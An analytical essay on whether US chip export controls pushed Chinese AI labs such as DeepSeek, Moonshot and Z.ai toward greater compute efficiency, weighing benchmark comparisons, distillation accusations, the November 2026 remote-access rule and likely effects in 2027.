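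The experiments behind DeepSeek's V3 may well have cost more than its final training run. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows from these disclosures that final runs took less than half of each company's R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek was similar, the compute behind V3 cost more than $11 million. Epoch AI found that MiniMax's figures, but not Zhipu's, fitted the idea that labs need fewer experiments when they can copy the leaders.

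This omission seriously weakens the claim that a leading model costs $6 million to develop. It matters much less for the comparison with Llama, because Meta's 30.84 million hours also exclude its earlier experiments.

### Comparing more than two models

A single American model does not represent American labs well. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table shows some of the models for which it gives both, with compute in units of 10²⁴ operations.

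| Model | Developer | Date of version | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 33 | 141.6 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | April 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 3.6 | 138.5 |
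| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 15 (speculative) | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as R1 and scored slightly lower, but this does not by itself show that Chinese labs have more efficient methods. Returns diminish as training runs grow, so a small run nearly always yields more capability per operation than a large one, and American labs had the chips to do large runs and did them. Comparing the quality of the labs' methods requires models that used similar amounts of compute.

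OpenAI and DeepSeek released such a pair in August 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about a third more compute than DeepSeek-V3.1 and scored one point higher, practically a tie. Alibaba's July Qwen3 model used as much compute as gpt-oss and scored almost six points higher, though the uncertainty ranges overlap (142 to 148 for Qwen3 and 135 to 143 for gpt-oss). Moonshot did about as well as Alibaba with slightly less compute.

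At this size, the best Chinese models seem to have had an edge over the one American model in the table. But OpenAI's open model was not its best model, and the labs rarely disclose the compute behind their other small models. Alibaba's results also show how much luck and individual choices matter. If the speculative figure is right, Qwen3-Max used three times as much compute as the smaller Qwen3 and got the same score.

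Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a much larger sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro with this equation:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the score after a correction for guessing, and $c$ is the training compute. The term $\delta$ captures progress that all developers share, $\nu$ is the effect of the developer, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual for the individual model. A developer's effect is equivalent to multiplying its compute by $10^{\nu/\beta_c}$. For DeepSeek, $\nu$ is 0.282 and $\beta_c$ is 0.789, so DeepSeek did as well as a typical small developer would with 2.3 times as much compute.

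The same conversion gives these values for the ten main developers:

| Developer | Country | Efficiency relative to small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | 62 |
| Microsoft | United States | 61 |
| 01.AI | China | 23 |
| xAI | United States | 13 |
| OpenAI | United States | 10 |
| Anthropic | United States | 9 |
| Alibaba | China | 7 |
| Google | United States | 6 |
| Meta | United States | 5 |
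| DeepSeek | China | 2 |

The Chinese developers are spread over almost the whole range, and DeepSeek comes last. Nvidia and Microsoft lead partly because they built many small models with the help of larger ones. The values for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are very uncertain, with a standard error equivalent to a factor of about seven to nine. The table shows no large advantage for Chinese labs as a group, although such an advantage should be visible in a table like this if it existed.

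DeepSeek does better in a separate estimate for 61 larger models from the main developers. The coefficients imply that it is about seven times as efficient as Meta, in line with the comparison of V3 and Llama. But Google is slightly ahead of DeepSeek, and OpenAI is about four times as efficient as DeepSeek. Alibaba is only a little better than Meta. Meta's low efficiency may therefore explain as much of the elevenfold gap between V3 and Llama as DeepSeek's high efficiency does.

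There are good reasons to doubt DeepSeek's low rank. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six operations per parameter per token. If the parameter counts include inactive experts, the formula overstates V3's compute by a factor of 18 and makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it was. They also relied on outside guesses about size and data for American models whose details are undisclosed, though leaving these models out did not change their main findings. The sample excludes reasoning models such as R1.

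Efficiency varies widely even among models from the same company. After adjusting for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A comparison of one Chinese and one American model can therefore easily show a large gap in either direction.

### What the compute gap and the time lag imply

Another approach compares whole countries. In the essay translated by Huxiu, Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from a unit of compute as standard scaling laws would predict. They reason that the United States had about eight times as much usable AI compute as China at the start of 2026. Chinese labs also had to use some of their compute to serve hundreds of millions of users, so by late 2025 they could train with about as much as American labs had in mid-2023. By this reasoning, Chinese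 models should have been at least two years behind. DeepSeek estimated the actual lag at three to six months, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated it at eight months.

Training efficiency improves every year in both countries, but Azhar and Petrovic explicitly assume that it stays roughly constant. This is the weak point in their analysis. American labs got far more from their chips in 2025 than in 2023, so a Chinese lab with an American lab's 2023 compute and 2025 methods would be less than two years behind, even without any special skill.

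A simple formula can allow for this. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, effective compute means training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Let $E$ be a country's efficiency and $C$ its compute, and suppose that effective compute at the American frontier grows by a factor of $g$ each year. If Chinese models today match American models from $L$ years ago, then

$$E_{CN}\, C_{CN} = \frac{E_{US}\, C_{US}}{g^L}$$

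Writing $R$ for the compute ratio $C_{US}/C_{CN}$ and rearranging gives the Chinese advantage in efficiency:

$$\frac{E_{CN}}{E_{US}} = \frac{R}{g^L}$$

A smaller lag or a larger compute gap raises the implied advantage. Faster yearly growth in effective compute, $g$, lowers it, because a lag of a few months then means a bigger difference in effective compute. If American training compute grows fourfold a year and methods do not improve, $g$ is 4. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, $g$ is 12.

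For the lag, Epoch AI found an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. With $R$ = 8, the formula gives these results:

| Lag | Advantage if $g$ = 4 | Advantage if $g$ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 7 months | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 14 months | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Assuming the average lag and no improvement in methods, the advantage is 3.6, close to the bottom of Azhar and Petrovic's range. Allowing for improvement reduces it to 1.9. At the longest lag it falls to 0.4, which would mean Chinese labs were less efficient than American ones. In July 2024, Liang guessed that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute for the same result, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.25.

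The compute ratio is just as uncertain. The ratio of eight covers all usable AI compute in the two countries, much of which is used to serve customers. China's share is also split among more labs, so the ratio between individual labs could be higher. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-5 took 4.4 times as much compute as training Qwen3-Max and 16 times as much as training Kimi K2 Thinking. With a seven-month lag and $g$ = 12, the smaller ratio implies no advantage and the larger one an advantage of 3.7.

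Changes in relative efficiency over time would be better evidence for the scarcity claim than its level in one year. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that the compute gap grew from threefold in 2023 to eightfold. If the lag stayed at seven months, the implied advantage rose from 0.7 to 1.9, or from 1.3 to 3.6 with the lower growth rate. Chinese labs would then have become relatively more efficient as their shortage got worse, as the claim predicts. But relative efficiency would not have risen if the overall compute gap had not changed much, as Epoch AI weakly guessed. Epoch AI thought the steady gap was why the lag had stayed about the same.

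### How much came from American models?

All these comparisons count everything a Chinese lab's models can do toward the lab's efficiency, including anything the models learned from American ones. In distillation, a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger model. The lab may pay for those outputs, but its compute total excludes the compute used to develop the stronger model, so its own compute appears to achieve more.

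On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Osmonbekov reports that they also claimed distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which the company put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance.

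American companies had made similar accusations in February. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Both companies compete with the Chinese labs and want stronger protection, but they also have usage records that outsiders cannot see.

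Distillation is unlikely to have replaced V3's training. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 100 billion tokens from American models would be less than 1 percent of that. Distillation also would not change the number of chip-hours DeepSeek used. The agencies' point about cost makes sense only if part of V3's capability came from compute that an American company had paid for. The figures on Claude, which Anthropic disclosed more than a year after V3's release, cannot show how large that part was.

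A small amount of such data can still be valuable after the main training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to teach reasoning to smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI estimated that ordinary training would have needed several times as much compute to match the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and a far larger multiple to match those on a mathematics test. It also estimated that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used.

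Savings from distillation on one or two tests overstate its general benefit, because a lab can choose training examples that suit those tests. Distillation also works less well for smaller models. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5 percent, while the Qwen models distilled from it scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. Labs also still have to do their own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Given these limits, Epoch AI guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" but does not close it.

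There is little evidence for that guess, but even a modest effect would change the result of the lag calculation. If distillation doubles what Chinese labs get from their compute, an advantage of 1.9 shrinks to about 1. If distillation triples it, an advantage of 3.6 shrinks to 1.2. American labs distil as well. OpenAI probably distilled its "mini" models from its larger ones, but it also paid to train the larger ones.

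A chip shortage gives a lab more reason to distil, so the controls may have encouraged the practice. If so, scarcity would have changed how Chinese labs work, but not in the way the scarcity claim describes, because a lab that distils is using the results of someone else's compute instead of finding a better way to use its own.

Distillation cannot explain the savings that DeepSeek measured within its own models. DeepSeek trained the mixture-of-experts and dense models it compared on the same data, and the size of V3's KV cache depends on the model's design, not its training text. The gain from distillation is less secure than these savings because it depends on access to the strongest American models, which their developers can restrict.

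## What this means for export controls

Whether scarcity made Chinese labs efficient is a separate question from whether US export controls failed, though people often treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second. Even if the controls prompted every one of DeepSeek's inventions, they could still have left the company worse off than it would have been with more chips. The controls could also have failed without changing anyone's methods, for instance because smugglers evaded them.

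### From efficiency to failure

Anyone who infers from the efficiency of Chinese labs that the controls failed has to accept four premises:

1. The controls caused the efficiency gains.
2. The gains made up for the compute that Chinese labs lost.
3. American labs could not use the same gains.
4. The US government designed the controls to prevent what the gains made possible.

The controls caused only part of the efficiency gains. Most of DeepSeek's methods extend ideas from before October 2022, and labs everywhere were already becoming more efficient. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, estimates that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 262,000 over 12 years. The controls had existed for only the last two of those years when DeepSeek released V3. Supporters of the controls accept that they had some effect. The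 Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) says they forced DeepSeek's team to look for tricks to get the most out of its hardware. The dispute is about how much efficiency the controls added, because only those added gains can count against them.

Only efficiency gains that the controls caused can offset the lost compute. Suppose the controls cut a lab's compute from 3 units to 1, and the lab then triples its efficiency. It has 3 units of effective compute, as many as it started with. But if it would have doubled its efficiency without the controls, it would have had 6 units, so the controls have halved its effective compute.

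RAND adds that if a lack of compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would be better off without 90 percent of their computing resources. Both replies count against the strong claim that scarcity leaves a lab better off, but they are weaker against the more modest claim that the controls achieved little. The modest claim requires only that efficiency gains kept Chinese labs close behind, and an average lag of seven months since 2023 is fairly close. But efficiency was not the only reason they kept up, since they also had legal H800s and later rented advanced chips abroad.

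People also disagree about what the controls were for. Brookings describes a central goal as impeding China's progress on AI, and a Chinese model as good as V3 counts heavily against the controls by that standard. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks they are meant less to stop individual projects than to limit the total compute China can use for training. One cluster of 2,048 chips is little evidence about that total. The AI Frontiers article *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI* (Miller, 2025) judges the controls by China's ability to make chips, the sophistication of its models, and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. DeepSeek's efficiency is relevant mainly to the sophistication of the models.

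### What happens when the richer lab copies

The premise that American labs could not use the same gains is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose an American lab has ten times as much compute as a Chinese lab, and both start with the same methods. The Chinese lab finds a way to get three times as much from each chip. It keeps the method private at first but later publishes it, and the American lab copies it.

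| Stage | Chinese lab's effective compute | American lab's effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1 × 1 = 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| The Chinese lab keeps the method private | 1 × 3 = 3 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 3.3 |
| The American lab copies the method | 1 × 3 = 3 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 |

If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, a tenfold gap amounts to a lag of about 11 months, and a 3.3-fold gap to a lag of about 6 months. The private discovery would therefore shorten the Chinese lab's lag by about five months, but the lag would return to about 11 months if its rivals copied the discovery.

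The last row is closer to what happened, because DeepSeek published its methods and Nvidia built some of DeepSeek's software into tools that American labs use. RAND likewise argues that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could use DeepSeek's discoveries to train more powerful models, if they had not already made the same discoveries in private. The gap could even grow to 13.3 if a method works better at large scale and gives the American lab a fourfold gain. But an American lab would gain little from copying methods that only recover speed lost to the H800's slow links.

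But copying takes time. If the American lab needs six months to adopt each new method and the Chinese lab finds one every year, the gap is smaller than tenfold half the time. A lab that keeps inventing can therefore hold a lasting advantage in methods even if competitors eventually copy each one. The lab could also stop publishing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says Chinese lab leaders reported no government pressure to keep their models closed, but it also cites press reports from July that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to the country's best models. Secrecy would make the second row of the table more realistic.

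The American lab can restore the gap by copying the discovery, but that doesn't undo the Chinese lab's progress. Suppose a dangerous capability, such as finding ways to break into computer systems, takes three units of effective compute. The Chinese lab couldn't reach it before the discovery but now can, whatever the American lab does. A gain that both labs share does no harm if the government's goal is to stay ahead, but if the goal is to keep that capability out of China altogether, any published gain in efficiency weakens the controls, including one from an American lab.

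### The case that the controls backfire

The strongest argument in Brookings' 2025 commentary is that export controls would help create a stronger competitor. It predicts that China will eventually make its own leading chips, and by then Chinese labs will also have the efficient methods they developed without them. Graylin and colleagues, who reported from an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, describe a related criticism that successful workarounds become permanent, while Washington can revise its controls at any time.

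An American lab can copy a published method in months, but it can't copy the skill of a team that has spent years learning to save compute. If Chinese labs keep saving compute after chips become plentiful, export controls will have given them something valuable. But the controls may explain only part of this skill, since High-Flyer had much of it before the controls, and ByteDance developed it with far more chips than DeepSeek had.

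Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because smuggling is profitable and hard to stop, and labs can improve their models with better algorithms instead of more hardware. It adds that countries increasingly compete over how quickly people put AI to use, and that small models are often good enough for that. But running even small models for hundreds of millions of users takes many chips, so a country with too few may find it harder to deploy AI widely than to train one good model.

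DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which calculate as fast as the H100. Chatham House therefore overstates what V3 can show when it also attributes DeepSeek's success to memory management and synthetic data "rather than access to the most advanced chips". RAND notes that if the government had fixed its rules sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which are 6.7 times slower at arithmetic. At that ratio, V3's main training run would have taken about a year instead of 54 days. The real delay would probably have been shorter, because the H800s reached only a fifth of their peak speed and the H20's faster links would have let it run closer to its own peak. Training on H20s would still have been a much harder test of whether good methods can replace good chips.

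Chatham House would keep the controls and add limits on the compute available for training powerful models, restrictions on who can query a model and at what scale, and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud. It objects to relying on any single point of control.

Nvidia has argued against the controls and has a large financial interest in selling to China. Brookings discloses unrestricted donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and says the donations did not influence its findings. These donors have mixed interests because they compete with Chinese companies but also sell computing abroad.

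### Slow effects on experiments and users

Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek's success came too early to show whether the controls work. CSIS attributes much of that success to the delayed effects of the flawed 2022 rules, which let Nvidia sell the H800. Chips that a lab bought in 2023 still work in 2025. CSIS does not expect the controls to stop China, only to "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts". Even that requires preventing large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei and its chipmaker SMIC from offering a good alternative to Nvidia, both of which are very difficult.

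The effect should grow as chips improve. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that a new generation takes two to three years to develop and deliver, while the 2023 rules set a limit at roughly the level of the H100. RAND estimates that hardware performance for a given price doubles every two years. At that rate, a lab that could buy only 2023 chips in 2027 would pay about four times as much for the same computing as a competitor with the newest chips. But the US government has moved the limit and now licenses sales of the H200. Tang and Tran conclude that these sales help Chinese firms make up for their compute shortage in the short term.

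The controls may also harm labs mostly in ways that outsiders can't see. RAND argues that limited compute restricts experiments and the service a lab can offer its users. Suppose a lab wants 10,000 chips, with 2,000 for its main training run, 3,000 for experiments and 5,000 for serving users. If it can get only 5,000 and still uses 2,000 for the main run, it has 3,000 left for everything else instead of 8,000. The lab still releases its model on time, but it has lost more than 60 percent of its capacity for experiments and users. Most of this loss wouldn't show up at first in a comparison of released models. Later models might be worse because the lab would have tested fewer ideas.

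DeepSeek's history fits this picture. It trained V3 and R1 successfully but then struggled to meet demand for them, and Liang continued to name chip bans as a problem. According to Graylin and colleagues, several people in the Chinese AI industry also argued that limited compute leaves less for safety testing. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and the same report finds that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules.

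The argument that controls need time also has a weakness, since supporters can repeat it after every good Chinese model. The Foundation for American Innovation predicted in January 2025 that the American lead in hardware would become clear and compounding as Chinese stockpiles aged. The hardware gap grew, but Chinese models stayed only months behind through 2025. The supporters' best explanation is that the controls never fully cut off access to advanced chips. Graylin and colleagues found in July 2026 that Chinese labs still trained their leading models largely on Blackwell-class chips, which they used through partners abroad. The small gap between Chinese and American models therefore suggests that the controls were weak as Washington enforced them, but it does not show that Chinese labs could do without advanced chips.

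Graylin and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They think the controls do hinder Chinese companies, but that those companies have adapted so thoroughly that tightening the controls further brings less benefit. They describe the policy as "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". They made this judgement four months before the US government restricted the overseas computing that much of the adaptation depended on.

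### Why a more efficient lab may want more chips

In his January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepted that DeepSeek had become more efficient but reached the opposite conclusion from Brookings. He argued that more intelligent models are so valuable that, when training gets cheaper, "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models" (quoted by CSIS). Each chip then produces more, so a competitor loses more when it is denied one.

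The Foundation for American Innovation compares efficiency gains in AI to fuel efficiency in cars. If Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same fuel, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. The comparison works well for inference. If a lab can serve 100 users per chip, losing 1,000 chips means serving 100,000 fewer users. If better methods raise this to 300 users per chip, the same loss means 300,000 fewer users, provided there is enough demand.

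For training, the comparison is less certain. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so roughly

$$\text{capability} = a \log(E \times C) = a \log E + a \log C$$

where $E$ is efficiency, $C$ is compute and $a$ is a constant. Doubling $C$ adds $a \log 2$ whatever the value of $E$. A more efficient lab starts from a higher level, but it gains no more capability from twice as many chips than an inefficient lab does. Amodei's conclusion therefore needs the further assumption that each step in capability is worth more than the one before. That may be true, for instance if a model becomes able to do a whole job instead of parts of it, but efficiency alone does not make it true.

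The labs' behaviour supports him so far. American companies have kept buying more chips as their methods improved, and according to the leaked transcript, Liang would gladly have spent all the money he was raising on chips. If efficiency had made large numbers of them unnecessary, Liang would have had less reason to want them.

Anthropic has a commercial stake in this argument both as a competitor of Chinese labs and as a buyer of chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the controls, expects that lifting them would raise chip prices for American companies, since Chinese buyers would compete for the same supply. Nvidia would like to sell to China, but it also benefits if people believe that efficient labs need more chips. Its market value fell by more than $600 billion in one day after R1, when investors briefly feared that efficient labs would need fewer.

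Much of the disagreement over export controls is about when powerful AI will arrive. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* contrasts Amodei's prediction of extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 with the view of Thompson and others that such advances may take a decade or longer. If they come soon, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a decisive advantage. If they come late, China will probably have its own chips by then, and American companies will have lost revenue from China for nothing. The two sides could therefore agree on how efficient DeepSeek is and still disagree about the controls.

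### The push towards Chinese-made chips

The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. This would hurt the United States even if no Chinese lab had become more efficient. A more recent Brookings commentary, *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, argues that continued controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs. It cites Zhipu's GLM-5 as a capable coding model built entirely on Chinese chips.

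Chinese chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. In a Hudson Institute analysis that favours the controls, Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. People who work with Huawei's chips told Graylin and colleagues that the chips were about two generations behind, and one described them as "less than H100". Huawei tries to compensate by linking up to 8,192 chips into one system, which helps with training but does much less to lower the cost of each answer. Labs' engineers also have to spend time adapting their models to the new hardware. According to congressional projections, a Chinese equivalent of the H200 will arrive in 2028, so this drawback of the controls may grow later.

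### The rule on overseas data centres

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from getting around them by renting computing in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule cut off much of the access Chinese labs had to advanced chips without importing them. Brookings had identified such rentals as a weakness in the controls almost two years earlier.

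Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers chips a data centre already has if it later changes how it uses them. Data centres that were already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The public can comment until 19 January, so the government may still change the details.

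"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, so about 758 H100s reach the limit. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer Blackwell B200s.

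DeepSeek could have completed V3's main training run on 758 H100s in about five months. A model like Kimi K3 would take much longer. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as K2, the training run needed about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion), which would take 758 H100s about a year at 400 trillion operations a second per chip. A lab could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several data centres and divide its experiments or users among them. Dividing a single training run is harder, because the limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that work as one system. The rule is therefore likely to affect large training runs most. In a general chip shortage, by contrast, a lab can protect its main run and cut back elsewhere.

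### Late models and less free use

The first reported effects come from anonymous sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The company hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

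The rule alone cannot have caused Z.ai to miss its target, since it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing services three more months. One of Reuters' sources attributed part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that such safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which started distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. Anthropic had linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot in September.

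These reports weaken the case that efficiency made up for the missing chips. If a lab falls behind when it can no longer learn from American models, some of its earlier progress came from compute that American companies had paid for. KIberblick, citing The Information, also reports that rented Nvidia chips overseas were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Moonshot's success with that model is therefore not evidence that a Chinese lab can reach the frontier without the chips the controls cover.

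Moonshot depends more on foreign computing than Z.ai does. Moonshot rents computing abroad to train its models, and Constantin reports that the company is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. If access to American chips is the main constraint, Moonshot should fall further behind schedule than Z.ai. If distillation matters more, the gap should be smaller.

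In November, DeepSeek had trouble serving its users. In *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, Lim (2026) describes Chinese reports that the company had restricted free users to save computing power. It cut off long conversations, which use more compute, and users noticed daily caps and a limit on how much text they could enter. This fits the argument that a chip shortage hurts deployment most. But growing demand can lead any AI company to limit free use, and the reports do not link DeepSeek's decision to the new rule.

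### GLM-5.4's repeated layers

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was still in training. The company says this 750-billion-parameter model matches models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, it would be a good example of a lab making up for missing hardware with better design.

Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, explains the design, in which each token passes through some of the layers twice:

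1. The first 26 layers process the token once.
2. The next 28 layers process it twice, with the same parameters both times. A small component decides how much of each new result to keep, because the numbers otherwise grow too large.
3. The last 24 layers process it once and produce the output.

The model has 78 layers but repeats some of them, so each token passes through the equivalent of 106. This takes up to about 36 percent more computation per token than it would without the repetition, while the number of parameters stays almost the same. To save memory, the second pass reuses most of the first pass's KV cache and adds only a short window of its own.

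Using a smaller model mainly saves memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with 750 billion parameters fits on ten H100s, while one with three trillion needs 38. The smaller model needs less arithmetic only if it also uses fewer parameters for each token. Z.ai also saved training compute by converting its existing GLM-5 model instead of training a new one from scratch.

Z.ai tested the idea on a model with 30 billion parameters. The version with repeated layers used about 10 percent more training compute and did better on all five tests Z.ai reported. Its score rose from 47.6 to 56.3 on the GPQA-Diamond science questions and from 71.7 to 75.1 on MMLU-Pro. These are substantial gains, but they do not show that the full model performs like one three or four times its size. The release includes no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4. In its documentation, Z.ai says only that the model beat its predecessor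 in 51 percent of comparisons and lost in 23 percent, without naming the tasks. In early outside coding tests, GLM-5.4 at its highest effort setting took about four times as long as a competing model.

The new rule cannot have led to this design, because Z.ai released the model only four days after the rule took effect. Earlier restrictions may have encouraged it, since Z.ai was already on the US Entity List. But the idea of reusing layers goes back to 2018, and an American lab was also working on it. Three days before GLM-5.4, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.4*), which runs its middle layers three times. The two releases fit the common-trend view well, and they suggest that Z.ai would have little time to benefit from the method before competitors used it too.

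### What each side should expect in 2027

The new rule makes it possible to state more definite predictions, as long as the government enforces it and doesn't grant many licences.

| Position | What should happen in 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The controls backfire | Chinese labs soon return to their usual pace, get more from each chip and train more models on Chinese hardware | Long delays without new efficiency gains large enough to make up for them |
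| The controls work slowly | Kimi K4 arrives around mid-2027 or later, labs restrict free use further, and the lag grows beyond its average of seven months | A stable or shrinking lag at labs that have lost access to overseas chips |
| Efficiency makes chips worth more | Chinese labs improve their methods and still try to get every chip they can, while American labs use similar methods to build stronger models | Leading labs buy less compute because better methods have made it unnecessary |

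If Chinese labs fell further behind, the restrictions might not be the cause, because American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time. H200 sales could also hide the effect of losing overseas chips. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, cites experts who expect the restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. If they are right, one bad year for Chinese labs would be weak evidence of how they will do over the next five.

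Release dates are also a poor test of whether scarcity makes labs efficient. A better test would measure how much capability each lab gets from a given amount of compute, after allowing for distillation. Moonshot might release Kimi K4 six months late even after finding a way to train it with half as much compute per unit of capability. In that case, the shortage would have made Moonshot more efficient even though the controls had slowed it down.
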